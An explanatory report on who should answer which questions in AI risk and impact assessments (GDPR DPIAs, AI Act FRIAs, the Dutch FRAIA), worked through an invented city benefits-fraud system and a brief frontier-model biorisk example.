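# Organizing the Expertise That AI Risk Assessments Require

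## What an AI risk assessment asks, and who fills it in

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgment of what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether the system may proceed. Organizations write one before they build or buy a system, and many write another when the system changes or moves to a new use. The document is often a long questionnaire with a decision at the end. Some questions need a lawyer, some an engineer, and some a person who knows the place where the system will run. A few have no technical answer because they concern what people should have to tolerate.

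In some organizations, a team of specialists divides the assessment questions. In others, one generalist assessor, often from privacy or compliance, answers them all. A completed form looks much the same in either case, so a reader cannot easily tell whether whoever filled it in knew the answers.

Suppose a city receives 20,000 applications for benefits a year and wants to use a system that flags 1,000 of them for fraud checks. Before the system starts, somebody has to write down what could go wrong and whether the city should go ahead.

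### The main forms and their legal status

The city's first obligation is probably a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires one when an organization's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Since May 2018, this duty has applied to the data controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) places the DPIA in an older family of privacy impact assessments, which countries such as Canada and Australia had well before the GDPR and which companies often did voluntarily.

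Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers (organizations that use a high-risk AI system), including public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA. The assessment covers personal data and other rights the system might affect, such as the right to equal treatment.

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to write a FRIA. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications. For AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as safety components, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

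According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the changes, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after the new date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if the city's system counts as high-risk and first goes into service in 2028, the city must complete a FRIA before switching it on. If the system is already running in 2027 and its design doesn't change, the city could have until August 2030.

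The amended Act leaves the GDPR's rules on DPIAs in place, and a city that scores applicants for fraud today almost certainly has to complete one. The European Union also let deployers copy overlapping parts of a DPIA into the FRIA, or refer to them. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for the Act, has to supply a questionnaire template that allows for this. The change saves writing, but it also makes it more likely that whoever wrote the DPIA will be given the FRIA too, including questions on rights that have little to do with data.

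Companies have internal versions, usually called "AI impact assessments". *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, found no agreed definition of the term but a fairly common set of steps, though their order varies. A company starts an assessment because of a law, a new product or a business concern. It then gathers information about the model and the system, weighs the risks against the benefits, chooses safeguards and tests whether they work. Some of these assessments are required by statute, and many are voluntary. Companies also use them to protect themselves, for example against employees pasting trade secrets into an outside tool, so the assessments may cover harms to the company that a DPIA would leave out.

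A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, writes its risk report about a model rather than one use of it. The report typically covers the model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them and the case for release. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules does not affect this duty, which is in a separate chapter. Developers can use an EU code of practice to show how they comply, but the code has limited legal effect and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

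The city would read a report of this kind only if its fraud system ran on a general-purpose model. The report would include nothing about benefit applicants, and the city might not find much else in it. Many of the companies that Berrick consulted had trouble getting the information they needed from outside developers, sometimes because the developer kept it secret and sometimes because the salesperson they spoke to did not know.

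### Four kinds of judgment

All of these documents mix four kinds of judgment, though in different proportions. Legal judgment concerns what the rules allow, such as whether the city may score people for fraud using data they supplied to claim a benefit. Technical judgment concerns what the system does, such as how often it flags an honest applicant. Domain judgment concerns what happens where the system is used, such as what a family lives on while a caseworker holds up its application. Ethical judgment concerns what is acceptable, such as how many honest applicants the city may put through a fraud check to catch one false claim.

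A single person can write an answer to that last question, but it is hard to answer well without the error rate from the engineer and the caseworker's account of how a delay affects a household.

Organization researchers have names for what happens when several people share such work. Expertise coordination means knowing where expertise is, recognizing where the work needs it, and applying it. In the city, this means noticing that the question on error rates belongs to the data team and getting that team to answer it. A boundary spanner carries knowledge and requests between groups with different expertise, such as a project manager who turns a lawyer's worry about discrimination into a test that an engineer can run. Role overload means having more demands in a role than the time and resources to meet them. The city's privacy officer could experience it if the FRIA were added to an unchanged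 load of DPIAs.

### Who fills it in

The evidence on how often one generalist completes a whole assessment is indirect. The main studies ask organizations which department is in charge, or ask practitioners how the work usually goes. Neither approach yields a count of assessments that one person completed. A more direct study would take a sample of finished assessments and record who answered each question.

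The department in charge is the easier thing to measure. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in the spring of 2024. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, give the share of organizations in which each department had primary responsibility for AI governance:

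| Department | Share |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

Half of the organizations surveyed put AI governance under privacy, legal, compliance or ethics. The figures are more than two years old and probably lean toward privacy, because an association of privacy professionals ran the survey. They also measure responsibility for AI governance as a whole, not for risk assessments specifically. A privacy department with that responsibility may have one employee or forty, and it may write assessments alone or send the questions to other departments.

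Sentinella and colleagues describe how a privacy officer could end up with questions outside privacy. Organizations that build AI governance from a privacy program commonly add AI questions to their existing privacy forms, which keep the same owner. Larger companies can split the tasks among several roles, while smaller ones look for one professional who understands AI, has experience in risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into working policy. This is good evidence that small companies want a generalist, but it doesn't show whether they find one or whether that person then works alone.

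Berrick consulted more than 60 companies during 2024, through a workshop, one-on-one interviews and other meetings, and found that the team leading a project typically completes the questions about the model and the system. That team may be outside the privacy department. If human resources wants to buy an analytics tool, for example, human resources fills in the form. Several companies expected the lead team to consult engineers, data scientists or risk staff. One sent certain questions straight to its technical and legal teams because it recognized that the lead team could not answer them. Berrick also saw a trend toward cross-departmental groups, and warned that chief privacy officers and their staff are not usually set up to take on AI governance alone.

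That suggests more collaboration than the premise of a single generalist does. But the companies were largely the Forum's own members and others interested enough to talk, and Berrick attributes his findings to "many" or "some" companies without giving numbers. Expecting the lead team to consult an engineer also doesn't show that it did. He reports that companies generally see the value of mixed teams, but that departments can still work separately in practice.

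The closest study of the people who write these assessments is by Wairimu and colleagues and appeared in October 2026. Between February and April 2025, they interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, including data protection officers, consultants, lawyers and engineers, with between 4 and 29 years of experience. They recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed a prepared guide, with room for follow-up questions. Participants checked their transcripts, and the researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

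The participants did not agree on whose job a DPIA is. Some named the business owner of the process, others the legal department, the security team or the data protection officer, who advises an organization on the GDPR and monitors its compliance. Several thought the data protection officer should conduct DPIAs, but one participant insisted that the officer should not, because the task belongs to the controller. Another described a compromise in which someone in the business is responsible but does not know enough, so the data protection officer supports the work or ends up leading it. In one organization without such an officer, the task went to whoever seemed to understand what a DPIA was, with help from colleagues.

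Two participants described assessors working largely alone. A consultant in Lithuania said that in "99% of the cases" an organization assigns data protection duties to one person. A privacy engineer in the United States with experience of more than 300 assessments did not usually see several people work on one together. Instead, a single businessperson would get the assignment, occasionally ask other teams for a fact, and handle the rest.

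These practitioners are experienced, so their accounts deserve some weight, but the 99% is an impression, not a count. It also concerns who holds data protection duties, which differs slightly from who answers each question in an assessment. The American engineer is also a critic of privacy assessments in general, calling them "just not substantial enough" and preferring another technique. Of the 26 interviewees, 6 reported too little or no involvement by colleagues or top management, while 19 discussed involving people inside and outside the organization. One-person assessments seem common enough for practitioners to recognize, but no one can estimate a percentage from these interviews. Wairimu and colleagues claim no statistical generality for their study, which used a mostly European sample and relied on people's accounts of their own work.

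The interviews give better evidence of how much an assessment depends on who writes it. Although published DPIA methods exist, including one from the French data protection authority, 14 of the 26 participants used methods they had developed themselves. Of the 22 who explained how they identify risks, half relied on brainstorming, discussion and professional experience. Asked whether assessments tend to be light or thorough, one participant said it depends "on a person who is writing it". Self-developed methods aren't necessarily bad, and Wairimu and colleagues think many professionals adapt theirs sensibly to the organization. But when a method consists mostly of the assessor's experience, the assessment has gaps wherever that experience does. One participant had encountered this in cases where the person performing the DPIA was "just a lawyer without technical knowledge" and the technical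 details were hard to discuss.

The AI Act adds to what that person has to cover. Six participants worried about the extra assessments it brings, and one of them called the problem "assessment fatigue" and the FRIA "just one more thing to do". Only 5 of the 26 said they had carried out a FRIA. Eight discussed combining it with the DPIA, some of them to save time and money. This is reasonable for duplicate questions, but a combined form needs an author who can handle both assessments. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that few people or teams are equipped to assess privacy, security and human rights together. One participant also said that a privacy team that starts assessing fundamental rights may be "invading some other team's scope".

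Much more research bears on whether the people doing this work know enough to do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns, so it covers more than risk assessment. The reviewers began with 45 papers they knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only studies that had engaged industry practitioners, such as through interviews, surveys or workshops, and read all 161 without using generative AI. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

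In the earlier studies, individual advocates often started responsible AI work without much of a mandate. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated positions for engineers and data scientists who specialize in responsible AI, designers, ethics specialists, and policy analysts. Deng and colleagues also found user-experience researchers and program managers coordinating between disciplines, which makes them boundary spanners even without the title. The teams are still short of people, and practitioners who go beyond their formal jobs to keep the work going report stress and burnout.

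New job titles have not given practitioners all the knowledge they need. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even practitioners with responsible AI tasks often lack the expertise or training for them. The clearest technical examples come from fairness testing, where many practitioners could not distinguish between two common measures of bias, disparate impact and equal opportunity. For the city, disparate impact compares how often the system flags people in each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it flags honest people in each group. The two measures can give different results.

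Suppose the 20,000 applicants fall into two groups of 10,000, and the system flags 500 in each. By the first measure there is no difference. Now suppose 300 of the flagged applications in group A are fraudulent but only 100 in group B, and the system misses no fraud. It has flagged 200 of the 9,700 honest applicants in group A, about 2%, and 400 of the 9,900 in group B, about 4%. An honest person in group B is about twice as likely to face a fraud check. An assessor who knows only the first measure would record in good faith that the system treats the groups alike.

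Software tools do not make up for an assessor's lack of expertise. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Other studies in the review found data scientists who put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand.

The knowledge missing on the non-technical side is mostly how to explain requirements to engineers. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggled to turn a policy into instructions an engineer could follow, and many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain governance goals in terms a development team could act on. Engineers, in turn, often lacked training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to managers or compliance staff. Simply adding specialists to help a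 lone generalist may therefore not be enough. The city's data team could compute the 2% and the 4% correctly and still send the lawyer a spreadsheet from which she can learn nothing about discrimination.

The count of 120 papers that mention a problem does not show how many practitioners have it, and researchers tend to publish about difficulties. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, but the city's fraud system is probably of the older type. A bigger drawback for the city is that Deng and colleagues left out research that dealt only with public-sector developers.

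## Listing the judgments and the expertise each one needs

The first step in building an assessment team, before choosing its members, is to list the questions it has to answer. Someone, usually the project leader, splits the assessment into single questions and records what kind of judgment each one calls for, who has the relevant knowledge, what evidence would answer it, and which other answers it depends on.

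Splitting is the harder part, because many assessment questions that look single contain several. "Is the system fair?" contains at least four. An engineer can work out how often the system wrongly flags people in each group, and a lawyer knows which groups the law protects. A caseworker knows how a wrong flag harms the applicant, and somebody has to judge how large a difference between groups the city should tolerate. As a working test, a question should be split if no one person could answer all of it from one body of evidence.

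### The city's list

The benefits example and its figures are invented. Of the 20,000 applications a year, 200 are fraudulent. The system flags 1,000 applications and catches 120 of the 200, so it wrongly flags 880 honest applicants and misses 80 fraudulent applications. The groups here differ in size, unlike the two equal groups used to explain the fairness measures. One group of 5,000 applicants gets 500 flags (10%), and the other 15,000 applicants also get 500 (3.3%). A flag delays payment by six weeks.

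The city's list might start like this, with only direct dependencies in the last column:

| No. | Question | Judgment | Who has the knowledge | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What problem should the flags solve, and what counts as fraud? | Domain | Head of the benefits service, fraud investigators | Past cases, including honest mistakes on forms | None |
| 2 | May the city score applicants for this purpose? | Legal | Lawyer in benefits and privacy law | Statutes, the terms on which applicants gave their data | 1 |
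| 3 | Which groups does equality law protect? | Legal | Equality lawyer | Statutes and court decisions | None |
| 4 | How many flags are wrong, and how much fraud gets through? | Technical | Data team, supplier | Test on applications with known outcomes | 1 |
| 5 | How do wrong flags differ between groups? | Technical | Data team | The same test, broken down by group | 3, 4 |
| 6 | What does a six-week delay do to a household? | Domain | Caseworkers, people whose payments the city has held up | Case files, interviews | None |
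| 7 | Could the city catch similar fraud with less harm? | Domain | Fraud investigators, caseworkers | Trial of other kinds of checks | 1, 4, 6 |
| 8 | Is the difference between groups unlawful discrimination? | Legal | Equality lawyer | Answers to 5 and 7, court decisions | 1, 5, 7 |
| 9 | Is the harm to 880 honest applicants acceptable? | Ethical | The accountable official, advised by the team and by applicants | The answers above | 2, 6, 7, 8 |

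The last column gives the order of work. Questions 1, 3 and 6 can start on the same day, while question 9 has to wait for answers to nearly all the others. A vague answer to question 1 does the most damage, because every other answer except those to questions 3 and 6 depends on it directly or indirectly.

The evidence column keeps people from answering with whatever figure is at hand. The supplier could truthfully tell the city that its system classifies 95% of applications correctly, since it correctly flags 120 and correctly passes 18,920. But a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly. Question 4 therefore asks for wrong flags and missed fraud separately. The system still has some value, because its 1,000 flags include 120 fraudulent applications, while 1,000 random checks would find about 10.

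A loosely worded question can also produce very different scores from the same facts. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams score a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the two. A likelihood under 5% scores 1 and one over 80% scores 5. An honest applicant to the city has a 4.4% chance of a wrong flag (880 of 19,800), which scores 1. But it is practically certain that at least one honest applicant will be wrongly flagged this year, which scores 5. With an impact of 4, the same delay scores 4 or 20, depending on whether the assessor was thinking of one applicant or the whole city.

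#### Discrimination needs the technical figures

A lawyer can explain which characteristics the law protects and what would justify a difference in treatment, but cannot tell from the statute whether such a difference exists. The flag rates show that members of the smaller group are three times as likely to get a flag, but the city might reply that the smaller group commits more of the fraud.

That reply can explain only part of the gap, however the fraud is divided between the groups. The split that favors the city most puts all 120 detected frauds in the smaller group and all 80 missed ones in the larger group. Even then, the system would have flagged 380 of the smaller group's 4,880 honest applicants (7.8%) and 500 of the larger group's 14,920 (3.4%), so an honest person in the smaller group would be 2.3 times as likely to face a fraud check. With the opposite split, they would be about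 4 times as likely. The data team can find the exact ratio by counting fraud separately for each group.

That count would be hard to get. A city learns about fraud mainly from the applications it checks, so it would not normally know that 80 cases got through. To estimate the number, it would have to check a random sample of unflagged applications, of which only about 1 in 240 is fraudulent. A sample of 2,400 would contain about ten cases. A lawyer who asks for "the error rate by group" may not realize that she is asking for months of casework, and the data team may not mention it unless someone asks what evidence supports the figure.

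The ratio doesn't settle the legal question either. If the two groups differ by ethnic origin, equality law clearly applies. If they differ by whether people apply on paper or online, the lawyer has to know who applies on paper. A caseworker might tell her that these are mostly older and disabled people. Whether the city can justify the difference then depends on what the system achieves and whether a milder method would be enough. The lawyer therefore has to work on discrimination twice, first to tell the data team which groups to compare and again when the results come back.

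Since July 2026, Dutch organizations have had some help with the comparison from a technical agreement called NTA 8047. The agreement, announced on Digital Government, the Dutch government's English-language site, gives practical steps for managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms.

#### Proportionality needs the caseworker

Judging proportionality means deciding whether a measure's harm is reasonable given what it achieves. The 880 wrong flags cause 5,280 weeks of delayed payment a year, or 44 weeks for every fraudulent application caught. A generalist could do that arithmetic, but she would not know how a week of delay affects an applicant.

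A caseworker might know that most applicants have no savings and fall behind on rent in the fourth week, or that the city offers an emergency advance that few people hear about. Or she might know that most flagged households keep an older benefit during the check and barely notice the delay. The delay totals 5,280 weeks in each case, but the harm is serious if most applicants fall behind on rent and mild if most households keep an older benefit.

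Her answer also changes how much the engineers have to prove. Under the Dutch government's assessment form, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm that does very serious harm to a fundamental right is proportionate only if the organization expects it to be highly effective and has no other option. If the harm is light, a small improvement may be enough. So the city cannot decide whether catching 120 of 200 frauds is good enough until it knows how the delay affects people.

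The caseworker may also suggest a solution, for example that the city pay flagged applicants while it checks them. This would remove most of the harm to the 880 and cost the city six weeks of payments to the 120 who are caught, though it might recover some of that money. An engineer asked to reduce harm would more likely try to reduce the number of wrong flags.

### A different mix for a frontier model

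Consider a second constructed case, in which a frontier developer has to judge whether a new model could help someone carry out a biological attack. That broad question also splits into several:

- What stops most would-be attackers now? Microbiologists with laboratory experience and people who have studied past attempts would know.
- Does the model get people past those obstacles? Evaluation scientists can run the tests, but biologists have to design the tasks and grade the results.
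- Can a determined user get around the safeguards? This is work for security specialists who try to break them.
- Who might try, and with what skills? Threat analysts, often in government, have the best information.
- Who may lawfully see and store the test material? A lawyer has to answer this before testing starts.
- How much added risk is acceptable, given that the same knowledge helps people who develop vaccines?

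These judgments depend on each other as strongly as the city's do. Suppose that 10 of 40 novices complete a planning task with a web search alone, and 18 of 40 complete it with the model. The evaluation team can report a rise from 25% to 45%, but its importance depends on whether planning was what held attackers back. If most attempts fail in the laboratory, a better plan may change little, and only someone with laboratory experience is likely to know where attempts fail. Few people know both the biology and how to evaluate a model, so the developer will probably have to pair specialists.

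The city and the developer need different expertise partly because they have different evidence. The city's caseworkers can describe delays they have seen, but the developer has no cases to study because nobody has carried out the attack with its model. Anyone could be at risk from such an attack, so the developer has no obvious group to consult, although public health officials could describe the consequences. The developer may also have to keep dangerous details from some of its own assessors. The lawyer might then have to rely on the biologist's summary, which makes it more important to record exactly what question the biologist was answering.

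### The FRAIA and its table of roles

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, known in Dutch as the IAMA) is the most developed public example of matching people to parts of an assessment. Utrecht University developed the form in 2021 for the Dutch interior ministry, and public bodies fill it in through group discussion. A second version appeared in February 2026. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the university simplified the form, added a separate guide and aligned the questions with Article 27 of the AI Act.

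Both versions have the same four main parts. Part 1, "Why?", covers the aim, the public values at stake, the legal basis and who is responsible. Part 2, "What?", covers the data and the algorithm. Part 3, "How?", covers what staff do with the output, how the organization monitors the system and what happens to the people affected. Part 4 covers fundamental rights. Version 2 adds a short closing part, in which the team weighs the interests and writes its advice.

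The first version, available in English as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), lists 16 roles. The guide to the second version, by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, has nine:

| Role | Version 1 (2022) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Project leader | All four parts | All four parts |
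| Legal adviser | All four parts | All four parts; may be a privacy officer or data protection officer |
| Domain expert | All four parts | All four parts |
| Commissioning client | Three parts | All four parts |
| Data scientist | Two parts | All four parts |
| Ethics adviser | Two parts | All four parts, if the organization has one |
| Head of information security | Two parts | All four parts |
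| Algorithm developer | One part | All four parts, if the developer is external |
| Citizen panel, interest group | Part 1 | All four parts, as "external stakeholders" |
| Data protection officer | One part | Can fill the legal role |
| Communications specialist | Two parts | Not listed |
| Management | Part 1 | Not listed |
| HR staff, data owner, other team members | One part each | Not listed |

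The second version's table grades each role in each part as essential, desirable or optional, so "all four parts" doesn't mean that everyone has to attend every meeting. Gerards and colleagues call the table an indication, not a gold standard, but they do tell organizations not to let one person carry out the assessment alone. At least two people present should understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the team doesn't depend on one person's account. A lawyer who can research fundamental rights is essential, particularly for Part 4.

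The form sets the minimum at a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, and recommends a group of four to seven. For the city, that minimum would leave out the caseworker. Gerards and colleagues say involving other roles is also crucial, but an organization short of time could read the three named roles as enough and then have nobody who could answer question 6.

The change for citizens is probably the more important one. In version 1, citizen panels and interest groups were included only in Part 1, where the team discusses the system's aim. In version 2, they can contribute throughout, including on fundamental rights, either by joining the assessment directly or by giving their views on a parallel track.

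Version 1 also comes close to the question-by-question method, because it lists the required roles under each set of questions. The questions about the reason for the algorithm require the commissioning client, the project leader and the domain expert, possibly with a citizen panel or an interest group. For the questions about public values, management and the legal adviser join the client, and the domain expert is not listed. A team using the form would still have to add the evidence and most of the dependencies, although many questions refer back to earlier ones. In version 2, for instance, the question on whether the algorithm is reasonable given its effectiveness refers to the team's earlier rating of how serious the harm is.

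A missing early answer can make later judgments harder. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed assessments for the interior ministry, all on version 1 of the form. They rated whether the answers to 570 questions addressed what the form asked, using privacy assessments where organizations supplied them, and interviewed the organizations. In three of the ten assessments, they could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made necessity and proportionality hard to judge in Part 4. Teams that had not established which rights were at stake and how badly the algorithm affected them also could not argue convincingly that the balance was reasonable.

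Incomplete answers were most common in the parts that needed the most specialized knowledge. They made up 39% of answers in Part 2, on data and algorithms, and 35% in Part 4, on rights, compared with 27% in Part 1 and 18% in Part 3. Some of the gap in Part 2 comes from people skipping repetitive questions rather than lacking technical knowledge. But the person writing the answers was not always an algorithm specialist, and teams often gave procedural answers to technical questions. For example, when asked about the quality of the data, some wrote down who checks it but not the results.

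Teams also interpreted the word "bias" differently. Some answered the questions about it by discussing data quality, some by listing the indicators the algorithm used, and some by discussing discrimination. The form's wording partly caused this, but separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence, would make the confusion easier to notice. In the city's list, "bias" could mean question 5, which goes to the data team, or question 8, which goes to the equality lawyer.

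Blijden and colleagues also found evidence against simply inviting more disciplines. The organizations said that mixed discussion worked reasonably well for the earlier parts of the form but was less useful in Part 4. Participants tended to argue from their own position, and most organizations had no human rights lawyer. Only one could afford to bring in a specialist. A broad group may be able to list the rights at stake, but it can't replace someone who knows what the courts have decided about them. In Version 2, which partly addresses this, the whole team brainstorms about rights, and the lawyer then does the research before the group meets again.

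These findings all come from five public bodies that volunteered, out of dozens the ministry approached. These volunteers may be better at the assessments than most. The evaluators could check whether an answer fit the question but not whether it was true, so the percentages measure how complete the answers were and may be a poor guide to their accuracy.

### What the rules require

Few binding rules specify whom an organization must include in an assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists what a FRIA must contain. The deployer has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The article doesn't mention lawyers,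 engineers or domain experts, so one generalist could legally write the whole document as long as it has the required contents.

The Act's introductory recitals go a little further. *Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, points out that Recital 96 suggests that deployers involve stakeholders. But a recital explains the law and does not create a duty. The GDPR, the older privacy law, is more specific. Article 35 requires the controller to seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate".

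NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. For the people involved in managing risk, NIST mostly recommends diversity. Under the Govern function, organizations should document roles and responsibilities, and a team diverse in demographics, disciplines, experience and background should inform decisions about risk. Under Map, which covers the context in which a system will run, they should involve people from different disciplines, with domain and user expertise, and document their participation, which leaves a useful record of who took part. But an organization could meet all of these recommendations with five people from different backgrounds, none of whom had ever handled a benefit application. Under a third function, Measure, NIST does recommend consulting domain experts, users and affected communities when the organization considers it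 necessary.

The University of California, Berkeley's risk-management profile for general-purpose AI adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models. Its main addition on this subject is to assign each task to whichever company in the supply chain has the information and ability to carry it out, so testing a model for dangerous capabilities falls mainly to the developer. The profile also recommends red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the city's system ran on a general-purpose model, the profile would show the city which questions to send to the supplier, but not which of its own staff to invite.

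ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on impact assessments for AI systems. Organizations that follow it assign responsibility for the assessment and identify the people the system may affect. Like NIST, the standard largely leaves the choice of specialists to the organization.

The UK toolkit, published in September 2026, is the most specific of the general frameworks. It calls for a multidisciplinary risk management team and lists eight groups: governance officers, senior leaders, data teams, AI practitioners, security staff, legal and compliance professionals, domain experts and end users. The list doesn't include an ethicist, although the team is supposed to identify ethical risks. One person may hold several responsibilities, which is sensible for a small department but also lets a generalist cover most of the list.

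The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines end users as people who engage with a system, such as staff or members of the public who use it to get a service. An applicant who never sees the city's fraud score fits that definition poorly, even though the score can stop her payments for six weeks.

So the city can comply with Article 27 without consulting anyone in particular, and it can follow most of the voluntary guidance with a team that cannot answer the assessment's questions. The FRAIA and the UK toolkit offer useful lists to check a team against, but both start from roles, so the city would still have to match each person to a question.

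### Two errors in drawing up the list

The more common mistake is to list job titles without the questions each person must answer. The FRAIA guide allows a privacy officer to serve as the legal adviser, which may work well for the city's question 2, on the use of applicants' data, but may not for question 8, on discrimination. Blijden and colleagues received six privacy assessments alongside the ten FRAIAs, and all six were reasonably to excellently completed. The weaker FRAIAs did not always identify the right legal provisions on other rights. The organizations knew data protection law better than the rest of human rights law, and a list showing only that a lawyer took part would not have revealed this.

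"Data scientist" has the same problem. If the city buys the system, its own data scientist may be able to test the output but know nothing about how the supplier chose the training data. An entry that names the question and the evidence would show that the city has to ask the supplier, preferably before it signs the contract.

Leaving out the people affected is harder to notice, because everyone at the city can say something about the effect of a flag. Blijden and colleagues found that teams often answered questions about effects on citizens from the organization's point of view, and that participants did not always realize the questions were about citizens. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, recommends involving affected groups and civil society early and throughout, alongside legal, technical and social experts.

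A caseworker can only partly stand in for them. She hears from applicants who call to ask where their money is, but probably not from those who borrow from relatives or who give up on the claim because they think the city has accused them of something. The city could interview people whose payments it held up in the past, and ask a local advice center about those who never complained. A dozen interviews would not show how common each problem is, but they could show the caseworker what to look for in the files, provided the city does the interviews before it answers question 6.

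## Deciding when one assessor is enough

A list of questions can also show that one person is enough to assess a system. If that person knows enough to answer every question, inviting five colleagues mostly wastes time. But assessors usually decide for themselves whether they know enough, and they can't notice that they are unable to answer a question they have never heard of.

### The case for one assessor

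A single author can keep the parts of an assessment consistent. When she describes the safeguards, she remembers which risks she listed, whereas six people writing separate parts may end up describing slightly different systems. She doesn't have to schedule meetings with co-authors, and the organization pays for only one person's time. If the assessment turns out to be wrong, everyone knows whom to ask, while in a team each member can assume that somebody else checked the part that failed.

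Research on teams also gives less reason to assemble one than managers might expect. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. On average, more diverse teams did slightly better, but the correlation was below 0.1 for each broad kind of diversity, including differences in people's jobs. Even at 0.1, diversity would account for only 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The link was stronger for complex tasks and creative ones, but seldom large.

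This is a reason to keep teams for complicated systems. It is weaker evidence for a lone assessor, because Wallrich and colleagues studied differences among teams, not people working alone. An average across many kinds of task also can't show how useful a particular specialist is. The city needs an equality lawyer because question 8 on its list is about equality law, whether or not mixed teams generally do better.

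Mixing professions can also have drawbacks. *The Effect of Functional Diversity on Team Creativity* (Chen, Presslee and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment with 40 pairs of business and engineering students. Mixed expertise made the pairs' proposals more original but less useful, with no overall gain. An assessment team wants some originality when it looks for harms that nobody has thought of, but mostly usefulness when it writes down what the city should do about them.

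The research closest to the choice between a generalist and a group of specialists is Bunderson and Sutcliffe's (2002) *Comparing alternative conceptualizations of functional diversity in management teams*. They measured two kinds of diversity in the management teams of business units. Dominant function diversity is the variety of main fields across a team, and intrapersonal functional diversity is the average breadth of its members' individual experience. Variety across the team had a negative effect on information sharing and on the unit's performance, while breadth within members had a positive effect on both.

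Kiss (2026), in *Role of Diversity in Team Performance*, gives the formula for one person's breadth, where *p* is the share of her experience in each field and *N* is the number of fields:

breadth = (1 − sum of all *p*²) / (1 − 1/*N*)

If the four kinds of judgment are the fields, a lawyer who has only practiced law scores 0 for breadth. Someone with half her experience in law and half in data science scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.75, or 0.67, and someone with a quarter in each field scores 1. A team of four pure specialists, one per field, would have the greatest possible variety and the least possible breadth. Going by Bunderson and Sutcliffe's results, that is the least promising combination. An organization ends up with it if it simply invites one expert for each kind of judgment.

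This finding is weak support for a privacy officer doing the assessment herself, because the managers in the study were mostly specialists. Their average breadth was 0.28, which, with four fields, corresponds to someone with about 88% of her experience in one field and 12% in another. Kiss also cites a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which managers were much broader, averaging 0.58, and both measures had a positive effect. Variety may do harm mainly when the specialists are too narrow to understand each other, though two studies can't establish that. Neither result concerns a person working alone, so they are better evidence for choosing team members with a second field, such as a lawyer who once worked in a benefits office.

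### What a lone assessor misses

If an assessor can't answer a question, her form will have a blank or a thin paragraph, but readers won't see a gap where she never thought to ask one. If the city's privacy officer assessed the fraud system alone, she would probably ask how long the city keeps applicants' data and who can see it. She might not ask how much fraud the system fails to flag, because little in privacy work leads to that question, and her form would still look complete to anyone with the same training.

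De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, argues that the forms contribute to this. Checklists and impact assessments are often written as if the person filling them in has a "view from nowhere", objective knowledge that doesn't depend on who they are or where they work. In practice, she argues, people's own experience, their employer's norms and the media all influence what they recognize as harm. While teaching AI ethics at an AI organization, she noticed that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias or overreliance. The two groups would presumably fill in an empty box for "possible harms" differently.

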